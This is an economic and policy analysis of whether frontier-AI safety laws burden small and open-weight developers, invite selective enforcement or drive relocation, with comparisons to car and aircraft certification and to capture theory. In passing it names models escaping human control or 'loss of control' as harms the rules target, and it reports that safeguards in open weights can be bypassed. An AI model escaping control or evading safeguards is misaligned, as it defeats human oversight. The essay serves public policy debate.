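# Do safety rules for frontier AI entrench incumbents or push small developers offshore?

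## The dispute, the rules and the comparison with cars and aircraft

Safety rules for frontier AI are laws and government programs that place duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They typically require developers to publish a safety plan, assess their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The rules are meant to prevent severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted such rules since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump added a voluntary federal program, and in July a group of House members introduced a bill to set national rules.

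Critics of safety rules for frontier AI say the cost will fall hardest on small developers and on those who publish their models for others to use. They also say that officials will enforce the rules against some companies but not similar ones, and that the work will move to other countries. Supporters answer that a legislature can confine the rules to a few very large companies, and some cite aviation regulation as the example to follow.

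Much of the public dispute is about whether AI companies that ask for regulation want to shut out competitors. Their motives are a poor guide to a rule's effects, because a company can sincerely want a rule and still gain from it, and one that seeks protection from rivals may not get it. The three claims are about effects, and evidence can help assess them.

### What would count for or against each claim

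The claim that safety rules burden small firms more than large ones rests on fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with a firm's size or sales. If the lawyers, tests and audits for a rule cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend one ten-thousandth. Figures showing that smaller firms under a rule spend a larger share of revenue on compliance would support the claim. So would a drop in new entrants, or a run of small firms selling out to incumbents (companies established before the rule took effect), provided that a comparable market without the rule saw nothing similar. It would count against the claim if firms below the legal cutoff spent nothing on compliance and kept entering the market, or took customers from companies above the cutoff. Concentration alone is weak evidence, because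 frontier models cost so much to train that the industry would have few leading firms even without rules.

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some firms and not to others whose conduct is similar. A count of fines cannot show it, because a company with many more products on the market gives a regulator many more reasons to act. The claim would be supported if firms with similar conduct were treated differently according to their size or political favor, and weakened if penalties matched the seriousness of the violation. Large developers can be targets too. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute worried that officials could "weaponize" the June 2026 order against companies at odds with the government, such as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and one of the largest developers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary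 federal vetting*.

Relocation can mean three things. A company may move its headquarters or its researchers. It may stay where it is but test, register or launch somewhere more lenient, which is called jurisdiction shopping. Or foreign rivals that are free of the rule may grow faster, without any company moving. Dated moves that follow a rule and free the firm from it would support the claim that rules push developers offshore. Threats to leave would not, nor would moves that lower taxes or wages explain equally well. Moving also does little to help a firm escape a market-access rule, which applies to anyone who sells in a territory, wherever the seller has its offices. A developer that leaves Paris for Texas must still comply with EU law when it sells to French customers.

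### Small developers and open developers

Critics tend to mention startups and open source together. A small developer earns or spends far less than the leading companies. An open developer publishes its source code, designs or model weights. Weights are the trained numerical parameters that determine what a model does. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall it.

Many developers are small or publish their model weights, but not both. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, is among the largest companies in the world, while many startups keep their weights private. A flat audit fee hurts a small closed startup but hardly affects Meta. Meta would have more trouble than the startup with a duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included such a "kill switch" requirement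 for models and their modified copies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compares nine sets of rules and commitments, finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

A rule can also harm small developers without applying to them. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) mentions Nous Research, which makes its models by training Meta's Llama further. If a rule led Meta to stop publishing weights, Nous would lose its starting point even if it were completely exempt.

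### Compute thresholds, evaluations and licenses

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a typical language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and well under the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because very large runs are so expensive that a high threshold exempts most small developers. But training compute is only one of the things that determine a model's abilities.

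An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers might put a model inside an isolated computer network and record how many machines it breaks into. In a test of safeguards, they try to get the model to give help it should refuse. Much of the legal argument is over whether the developer, a government body or an outside firm runs the test. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The price of a thorough evaluation depends on the number and difficulty of the tests and hardly at all on how many customers the model has, so it is largely a fixed compliance cost.

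Licensing means requiring official permission before acting, and that permission can apply to different people or things. A driver's license covers a person, for example, while an aircraft type certificate covers a design. For AI, a government could license the developer, each model, or the evaluator who tests the models. A startup would need a developer license before releasing its first product, while a model license would add a wait before every release. OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023. None of the AI laws since adopted by California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

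### Who holds which position

David Sacks makes the first and third claims most forcefully. He is a venture capitalist who was White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's council of science advisers. While czar, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture is when a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with waiting in line. He argued that models would queue for approval and the US would handicap itself against China.

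Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many regulated industries stay competitive, and pointed to the more than 3,000 restaurants in San Francisco. The example gives his argument limited support, because a restaurant needs far less capital than a frontier model and, unlike an AI developer, doesn't compete with suppliers overseas.

Sacks prefers product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm that a product causes, to an approval process, as Constantin (2026) described in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. By October he had narrowed his objection. Anthropic had drafted a bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Sacks wrote in a post that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety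 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The remaining disagreement is about where the threshold is set and whether it stays there, which is much easier to test than a disagreement about regulation in general.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz speaks for technology startups, which *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls "Little Tech". Matt Perault, who spent more than eight years at Meta before joining the firm, told Lawfare that compliance costs affect large and small companies differently. The firm accepts exemptions in principle, but Appenzeller and Perault want thresholds based on revenue rather than training cost or computation, because a startup can spend $100 million of its investors' money on research and training before it earns much. The firm makes its money from startups, so it has a clear interest in the dispute, as Anthropic does.

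Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and Coursera, objects to regulating AI models at all. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, compares them to electric motors. A motor can drive a blender or part of a weapon, and nobody can tell which from its horsepower, so Ng argued that governments should regulate applications instead. He also said that large companies hype fear to obtain licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and that some would rather not compete with open-source software. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he made much the same accusation in September 2026.

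Ng accepts some rules. The 2023 statement proposed heavier duties for companies with very many users, on the grounds that they can afford to comply. Supporters of AI safety laws use the same reasoning to defend the exemptions in those laws. Ng's letter *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) called the voluntary June order "a reasonable compromise".

Open developers also worry that new rules could restrict or even ban open models, on purpose or by accident, a fear Lambert and Xu (2026) express in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic did not sign a letter defending open-weight models that summer and published its own position instead.

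The fullest statement of the other side is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argues that laws requiring only transparency made sense while the risks were vague, but that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. He writes that the best analogy is to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", technologies that the economy depends on but that can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with protections against political favoritism.

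Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would bring fresh accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance, and it did. Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors, and that many rules it backed exempt firms below a set revenue or training budget. But his essay also makes an admission that supports the critics. Writing about Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, he says that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to consume 95% of the compliance effort. A company with thirty employees might not be able to absorb that waste as Anthropic can.

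Six representatives, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends its exemptions by saying that it reaches "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, because coverage depends on substantial spending on AI research and development (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would also replace differing state rules with one national standard. The startup investors similarly object to differing state laws, which Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* favor large platforms with the money to navigate them.

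### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Status | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers above a compute threshold and a revenue line | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Same criteria as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
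| Illinois SB 315 | Approved 2026 | Frontier developers and their outside evaluators | Similar, plus mandatory third-party evaluation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties already apply | All general-purpose models, with a stricter upper tier | Documentation and copyright policy; in the upper tier also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| US executive order | Signed 2 June 2026 | Developers who volunteer models with advanced cyber abilities | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release |
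| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Large frontier developers, in tiers by size | Risk framework, independent audits, incident reports |

The state laws resemble one another because legislators drew on the same companies and experts, and because stricter proposals failed. CSIS found that legislators in both California and New York included mandatory outside evaluation in their bills but removed it before the final versions.

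Under the executive order, unlike the statutes, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that officials may be able to widen or narrow the program without public notice. NOTUS reported that the order disclaims any power to create mandatory government licensing. Still, a government can act against a developer without a safety statute. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were soon calling his ad hoc measures worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

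No committee had taken up the FRONTIER Act by late August, when Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor wanted a vote in September. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

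### How cars and aircraft reach the market

Amodei's phrase about cars, airplanes and drugs runs together US systems that work in opposite order.

A US carmaker certifies its own products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards with measurable requirements for brakes, lights, crash protection and so on. The maker satisfies itself that a car complies, fixes a label to the car declaring as much, and starts selling. NHTSA approves nothing beforehand. It checks afterwards, by buying and testing some cars, collecting complaints and opening investigations. A maker that finds a safety defect must tell the agency and the owners and repair the cars free of charge, even if they met every written standard, and NHTSA can seek fines from a company that reports late. This is self-certification. The European Union uses type approval for cars, in which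 an authority approves the design before sale. (The DMV has no part in any of this. It licenses drivers and registers vehicles.)

An aircraft maker ordinarily needs three approvals from the FAA. The type certificate covers the design. The maker and the FAA settle which airworthiness standards apply, including any special conditions for novel features, and the maker then shows compliance through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The production certificate covers the factory, whose quality system must ensure that each aircraft matches the approved design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can enter service. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order owners to fix it or stop flying. The FAA authorizes engineers and organizations, many of them inside the manufacturers, to make a large share of the technical findings. Amateur-built and light-sport aircraft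 follow easier routes.

For a small company, the timing of compliance costs matters as much as their size. A carmaker pays for its tests and can then sell at once, though it risks a recall. The maker of a new airliner or business jet pays for years of certification work before it delivers anything, so it needs financing for those years.

The state AI laws are much closer to the car system than to the FAA's. A developer declares how it manages risk, releases the model and answers for it later. But the laws have no equivalent of the federal car standards, since the developer measures itself against a framework it wrote. Amodei's proposal is closer to the aviation system but may not go as far. An aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA approves it, whereas he asks for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. Whether models would queue for approval, as Sacks predicts, depends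 on whether a developer may release one while the government is still deciding.

### Where AI differs

Two of the FAA's three approvals exist because physical copies of an aircraft vary, and one may have a bad weld in its wing. Copies of a model's weights are identical and cost almost nothing to make, so one evaluation could in principle cover them all, which should make approval cheaper than in aviation. That saving disappears once users modify their copies, because a modified model may behave very differently from the one that passed the test.

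A customs officer can stop a car or an aircraft at the border, but a developer can serve a model to California from a data center almost anywhere. Regulators can still enforce a market-access rule through that developer's paying customers, but enforcement is much harder when people download a model's weights for free from a foreign website.

The largest difference concerns recall. A model that runs on its maker's own servers is easier to recall than any car, because the maker can change or withdraw it for every user at once. When the government cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable, the models were back within three weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody can change or withdraw every copy of an open-weight model after release. Its developer can't count on safeguards trained into it either. Fortune also notes that researchers have shown that an attacker who has the weights can always bypass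 such safeguards. Car-style regulation depends on the power to fix a product after sale. The argument for checking before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, whose developers are among those the critics most want to protect.

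## What economic theory predicts

### Fixed costs and exemptions

If a safety rule costs every developer the same amount, F, each year, a developer with annual revenue R spends F/R of its revenue on compliance. That share halves each time revenue doubles. If F is $5 million, a rule that applies to everyone costs developers earning less than $500 million more than 1% of their revenue, while a rule that exempts them costs no developer more than 1%.

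| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the fixed part of the cost falls more heavily on small companies. If a rule also costs two cents per dollar of sales, that adds the same 2% for every company. The gap also narrows when duties apply to each model. At $5 million per model, a company with $5 billion in revenue and ten models would pay $50 million, or 1% of its revenue, the same share as a company with $500 million in revenue and one model.

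The exemption spares the smallest developer the entire cost. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue now pays the largest share of its revenue, ten times the share paid by a $5 billion competitor.

A revenue threshold also gives companies near it a reason to stay below it. If a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, and crossing a $500 million threshold costs it $5 million a year, it needs another $25 million in revenue to break even. A developer that could bring in $510 million in revenue would therefore make more profit by stopping at $499 million. The range in which growth doesn't pay equals the rule's annual cost divided by the profit margin, so at the same margin a rule costing $50 million a year would make the range $250 million wide. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms just under a threshold bunching, and they have looked for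 it around many size limits. Firms can bunch by turning away business, splitting in two or selling out to a larger company.

Bunching probably matters less in a fast-growing industry. A developer whose revenue is doubling every year passes through a $25 million range in less than a month, and holding it back would be a bad decision for its investors. A legislature can also reduce bunching by phasing in the costs. If the $5 million were phased in as revenue rose from $500 million to $1 billion, each extra dollar of revenue would add one cent in costs, and no single sale would trigger the full amount.

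### Capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler offered an explanation for why a government would adopt a rule that hurts small firms. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. This idea is now called "regulatory capture", though Stigler never used the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*).

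Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have the government limit entry than give it a cash subsidy. A subsidy attracts new firms that share it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959 even though freight grew greatly, and later more than 5,000 applications for new licenses arrived each year. Voters tolerate this, he argued, because each loses too little to study the matter, while the industry gains enough to reward politicians with votes and money.

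Stigler's statistics were much weaker than his examples. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations won state licensing earlier, using eleven occupations from barbers to physicians, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Fifty years later, a critique in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still favor large firms. His examples are drug approval, where established companies handle the fixed costs better than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, which he links to the exit of many smaller banks.

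Stigler also predicted that small firms gain influence when decisions become political, a point critics of AI rules rarely mention. A firm's influence in a market depends on its output, but politicians also consider the number of firms and votes. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler considered this pattern typical of industries with many firms, and exemptions for AI startups fit it well.

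His strongest cases also all involve official permission to enter a market, which the AI laws adopted so far do not require. His theory therefore gives more reason to worry about licensing developers than about making the largest ones publish safety plans.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled this in a market with one dominant firm and small competitors that take its price as given. When a rule raises the small firms' production costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or take over their customers. The dominant firm can profit immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, unlike a firm that sells at a loss to ruin its rivals. They noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost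 to the dominant firm.

The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. With its output held constant, the price rise is

Δp = ΔMC × (1 − s)e_S / [(1 − s)e_S + e_D]

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, s is the dominant firm's market share, and e_S and e_D measure how strongly the small firms' supply and total demand respond to price. Take a dominant firm with 60% of the market, e_S of 2 and e_D of 1. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' unit cost then raises the price by about $4.40, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less. If buyers can easily switch to something outside the rule, such as a free foreign model, demand responds more strongly. With e_D at 3 the price rises by only $2.10.

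But most of the cost of a safety evaluation is fixed, so it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) extended the argument to fixed costs and found that a firm can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much or more, as long as this drives a rival out of the market or keeps one from entering.

In a textbook market with two equal firms, each earns four-ninths of what a monopolist would. If a monopolist would make $900 million a year, each firm makes $400 million. Suppose one firm persuades the government to adopt a rule that costs each firm $400 million a year. Its rival has nothing left to gain by staying and leaves. The firm that lobbied for the rule then makes $900 million before the cost of the rule and $500 million after it, which is $100 million more than it made before. It would also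 gain from a costlier rule, as long as the cost stayed below $500 million. The argument depends on the rival believing that the other firm will stay in the market.

If a rule cost each firm $5 million a year, both firms would stay in the market and earn $5 million less. The rule could deter a startup that expected to make less than that, but this would do little for an incumbent unless the startup would have grown into a serious competitor. In theory, then, exclusion is plausible when compliance is expensive relative to the rival's profits. This seems more likely with a slow approval process than with a requirement to publish a safety plan.

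Exempting small rivals reverses an incumbent's incentive to support costly rules, because the incumbent pays compliance costs that they avoid. The incumbent could still gain at the expense of a medium-sized rival just above the exemption threshold. Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a firm may argue for higher costs on itself because it expects them to leave it with fewer competitors. The warning applies to AI companies that ask for rules, since their willingness to pay doesn't prove that they are acting in the public interest.

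Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that when a dominant firm raises its rivals' costs, prices can fall in some markets. Small firms' profits can even rise, because the dominant firm raises its own price enough to protect them. A company that helps to tighten a standard must also meet it. Puller (2006) described firms as weighing the advantage of raising rivals' costs against a "ratchet" effect, in which showing that a better technique works leads the regulator to demand more of every firm, including the one that invented it. A developer that demonstrates an expensive new safeguard faces the same trade-off.

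### Bootleggers, Baptists and the regulator

Open self-interest is a weak political argument, so groups that stand to gain from a regulation benefit when others support it on moral grounds. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competition. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and the two groups didn't have to conspire or even like each other.

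The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It calls many of the advocates sincere and thinks that intense competition gives developers a motive to seek protection. But it describes a market where five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Those figures show that incumbents would like protection but had not obtained much of it.

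Yandle's theory explains coalitions but can't be used to judge whether a rule is good. A safety law may save lives and also benefit the "bootleggers" who support it for profit. The theory also fits the opponents of AI rules, who include both investors with money in startups and people who believe in open source on principle.

Yandle's account of regulators bears more directly on the claim of selective enforcement. He began by assuming that officials tried to keep society's costs low but made foolish mistakes. He came to think they were trying to minimize their own risk of error, their enforcement work and the anger of legislators. Such officials prefer simple, uniform rules, even where those rules suit small firms poorly. Fear of legislators can also affect which firms they target. Yandle cited research by Faith, Leavens and Tollison, who found that the FTC was less likely to act against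 companies headquartered in the districts of congressmen on its oversight committees.

That finding concerns a single agency, and it predicts favoritism toward politically connected firms, which are not always the large ones. A large company may have more allies in the legislature, but a local startup may have one who is very determined to help it. Cases against small firms cost less to win, while cases against large firms bring more publicity and protect more customers. Theory therefore does not predict in general whether an agency will pursue small firms or large ones.

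### What researchers say about capture in AI

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper's definition of capture covers any policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, including a failure to regulate.

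Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One said that developers had not yet commercialized their products well enough to want regulatory protection, which is no longer true of the leading companies. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry mattered little compared with the billion-dollar cost of a training run. That is still a good objection for frontier models, but it doesn't apply to a startup that adapts someone else's model for $5 million.

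The interviewees most often described influence through agenda-setting, or framing the debate, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. One expert described a version of raising rivals' costs, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors must match them. Others said companies in Europe had instead pressed for looser rules, including a wider open-source exemption and higher compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. Two experts cited the French startup Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

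The study's interviewees were a small sample, chosen partly through personal referrals, and they gave their opinions when no general-purpose AI rules were being enforced in the US, the UK or the EU. Most did not think capture had already happened in the US. The study is mainly useful for correcting the assumption that capture always means too much regulation.

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, revives the older worry about regulatory capture. It describes the injustices that captured rules could cause and criticizes several proposed remedies. It argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few companies hold much of the power. Those conditions make capture more likely and are reasons for caution about how a government writes the rules, but they don't show that capture has occurred.

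Other recent work supports the view of Wei's interviewees. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use evaluations and alignment techniques to exert legal influence against oversight. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps corporate influence on AI policy. The AI Accountability Lab's summary of the study reports 249 cases matching known patterns of capture in 100 articles published around the EU negotiations and three international AI summits. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and it does not measure losses to competitors.

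### How a safety rule can help small firms, and why exempting them has a cost

An unknown developer has trouble proving that its model is safe. Suppose a hospital would gain $1 million from a safe model and lose $3 million from an unsafe one. It thinks a famous company's model is 99% likely to be safe and a startup's 70%. On average, the hospital would gain $960,000 from the famous company's model and lose $200,000 from the startup's, so it wouldn't use the startup's even if it were free. If a trusted test raised the hospital's confidence in the startup's model to 95%, its average gain from that model would be $800,000. The test would help the startup far more than the incumbent, whose customers already trust it.

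This works only if the test detects real dangers and buyers believe the tester. The argument also supports offering certification more clearly than requiring it, because a safe startup has good reason to buy it voluntarily. R Street Institute favors private assurance for this reason, comparing it with insurance and credit ratings. However, some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that private auditors would depend on the companies they assess or come to share their outlook.

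The stronger argument for making safety rules mandatory is that a model can harm people who never bought it. David Sacks would rely on lawsuits, but a court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, and a $5 million precaution would reduce that chance to 0.1%. The precaution prevents $18 million of expected damage. A company worth $20 billion would take it, because it would have to pay for the damage itself. A startup worth $50 million is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because it couldn't pay for all the damage. It can lose at most $50 million, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by only $450,000, and it has no financial reason to spend the $5 million.

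Exempting firms with low revenue can exclude the firms that liability deters least. This does not matter much if their models can do little damage, but it is serious if a company with hardly any revenue can build a dangerous model. Compulsory insurance would be an alternative to regulating such companies directly if insurers could price the risk. Even the largest developers would be unable to pay the damages from a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

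### When a developer would move

A developer has a reason to relocate when

C > M + L

where C is the yearly compliance cost it avoids by moving, M is the cost of the move spread over the years it will last, and L is the profit on sales it loses. Suppose C is $5 million and a move costs $15 million, or $3 million a year for five years.

If the rule applies where a model is developed, for example by requiring a license to train a large model there, the developer can leave and keep selling to the same customers. L is then zero, so leaving saves the developer $2 million a year. M may be far lower than $3 million if the developer can satisfy the law by renting a data center abroad while its researchers stay where they are.

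Under a market-access rule, C is zero for a developer that moves but keeps selling in the territory, so moving wastes money. To escape the rule, the developer must give up the market. A developer with $200 million of sales there and a 20% profit margin would lose $40 million to save $5 million. One with $10 million of sales and the same margin would lose only $2 million, so it would do better to withdraw, which doesn't require moving an office. A costly market-access rule without an exemption is therefore more likely to leave customers in the territory unable to buy small developers' products than to make those developers relocate. Open developers that give their models away have few sales to lose, so the threat of losing the market influences them less.

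Stigler made an early version of this argument in his article. He argued that regulating only part of an integrated market fails because buyers turn to the unregulated part, and he observed that states licensed occupations with national job markets, such as engineering and college teaching, only partly or not at all. A market-access rule prevents this by covering outside suppliers too.

It also holds foreign competitors to the same duties inside the territory. Those competitors don't face the duties in other countries, but once a developer has paid a fixed cost to comply at home, serving a customer abroad costs it no more than before. A rule that delays a model or limits its abilities in every country would put the developer at a greater disadvantage.

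### Conditions for the three claims

| Claim | More likely to hold if | Less likely to hold if |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fall hardest on small and open developers | Fixed costs are high compared with their revenue; no exemption covers them; they need permission before their first sale; duties require control over downloaded copies | Exemptions cover them and the models they build on; costs grow with size; a trusted certificate wins them customers |
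| Officials enforce the rules selectively | Standards are vague; decisions are secret; the agency depends on politicians with favorites | Duties are measurable; the agency publishes its reasons; courts can review its choices |
| Rules drive work to other countries | Duties depend on where development happens; moving is cheap; foreign sellers are free of the rule | Duties apply to everyone who sells in a large market; the market is worth more than compliance costs; officials can enforce the rule against foreign sellers |

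## Statistical studies of compliance cost and firm size

### What US firms spend

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that, across the US economy, the share of a firm's spending that goes to compliance rises until the firm has about 500 employees and then falls. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, the share would fall steadily as firms grew.

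Company accounts don't list the cost of complying with regulation, so the researchers estimated it from the tasks employees do. They scored 19,636 tasks from a database of occupations by how closely each relates to regulation. They then combined the scores with wage data from a government survey of about 1.2 million establishments between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory work. This share averaged 1.34% under a strict definition and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax compliance.

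The share of the wage bill spent on compliance was 47% higher at firms with about 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18% higher than at the largest. The largest firms' share was therefore about a quarter higher than the smallest firms'. The pattern held within industries, within states, and when the researchers compared the same firm at different sizes.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small businesses and the fall to economies of scale, since a large firm can assign compliance work to specialists. This matches the prediction that companies just past an exemption pay the largest share. US law has many exemptions that end at different sizes, which would turn a single jump into a gradual rise. The researchers also tested whether agencies' enforcement efforts explained the pattern and found no evidence that they did. This is weak evidence against the idea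 that officials are harder on firms of a particular size, and it can't rule out an agency singling out one company for political reasons.

The study measures what firms spend, so a small firm that ignores a rule appears to have low compliance costs. It leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules, and it can't count firms that never opened because of them. It also omits spending on outside lawyers and consultants. Industry surveys put this at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a startup with no lawyer on staff probably relies on them more. The study is also harder to apply to AI because a developer may spend more on computing than on wages.

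By contrast, in an older, widely quoted 2010 report for the Small Business Administration, Nicole and Mark Crain estimated that federal regulation cost $10,585 per employee per year in firms with fewer than 20 workers and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. About 70% of their $1.75 trillion total came from comparing countries' incomes with a World Bank index of regulatory quality, which relies on people's opinions. The Congressional Research Service criticized that method in 2011.

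A separate weakness of the Crains' comparison by firm size is that environmental rules account for the whole gap. They put the cost of these rules at $4,101 per employee in the small firms and $883 in the large ones. Without them, the small firms would have had slightly lower costs than the large ones.

Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do environmental regulations disproportionately affect small businesses?*, compared the size of US manufacturing plants with the pollution control spending the plants reported to the Census Bureau. Their estimate therefore captures the combined effect of exemptions, lighter enforcement and economies of scale. They found no extra burden on small plants. A small plant can belong to a large company, so the finding is weaker evidence about small companies, but it removes much of the support for the Crains' conclusion.

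### France's 50-employee rule

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it takes on new duties, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and appointing a union representative. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this threshold to estimate the combined cost of the duties without adding up the cost of each one.

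Most economies have many small firms and progressively fewer large ones, and a graph of the logarithm of the number of firms against the logarithm of their size is close to a straight line. In French data for 1995 to 2007, however, more firms than the line predicts report just under 50 employees, and fewer report just over. Beyond that gap the line resumes at a lower level, as if every regulated firm were smaller than it would otherwise have been. From these distortions, the researchers calculated that the duties that begin at 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

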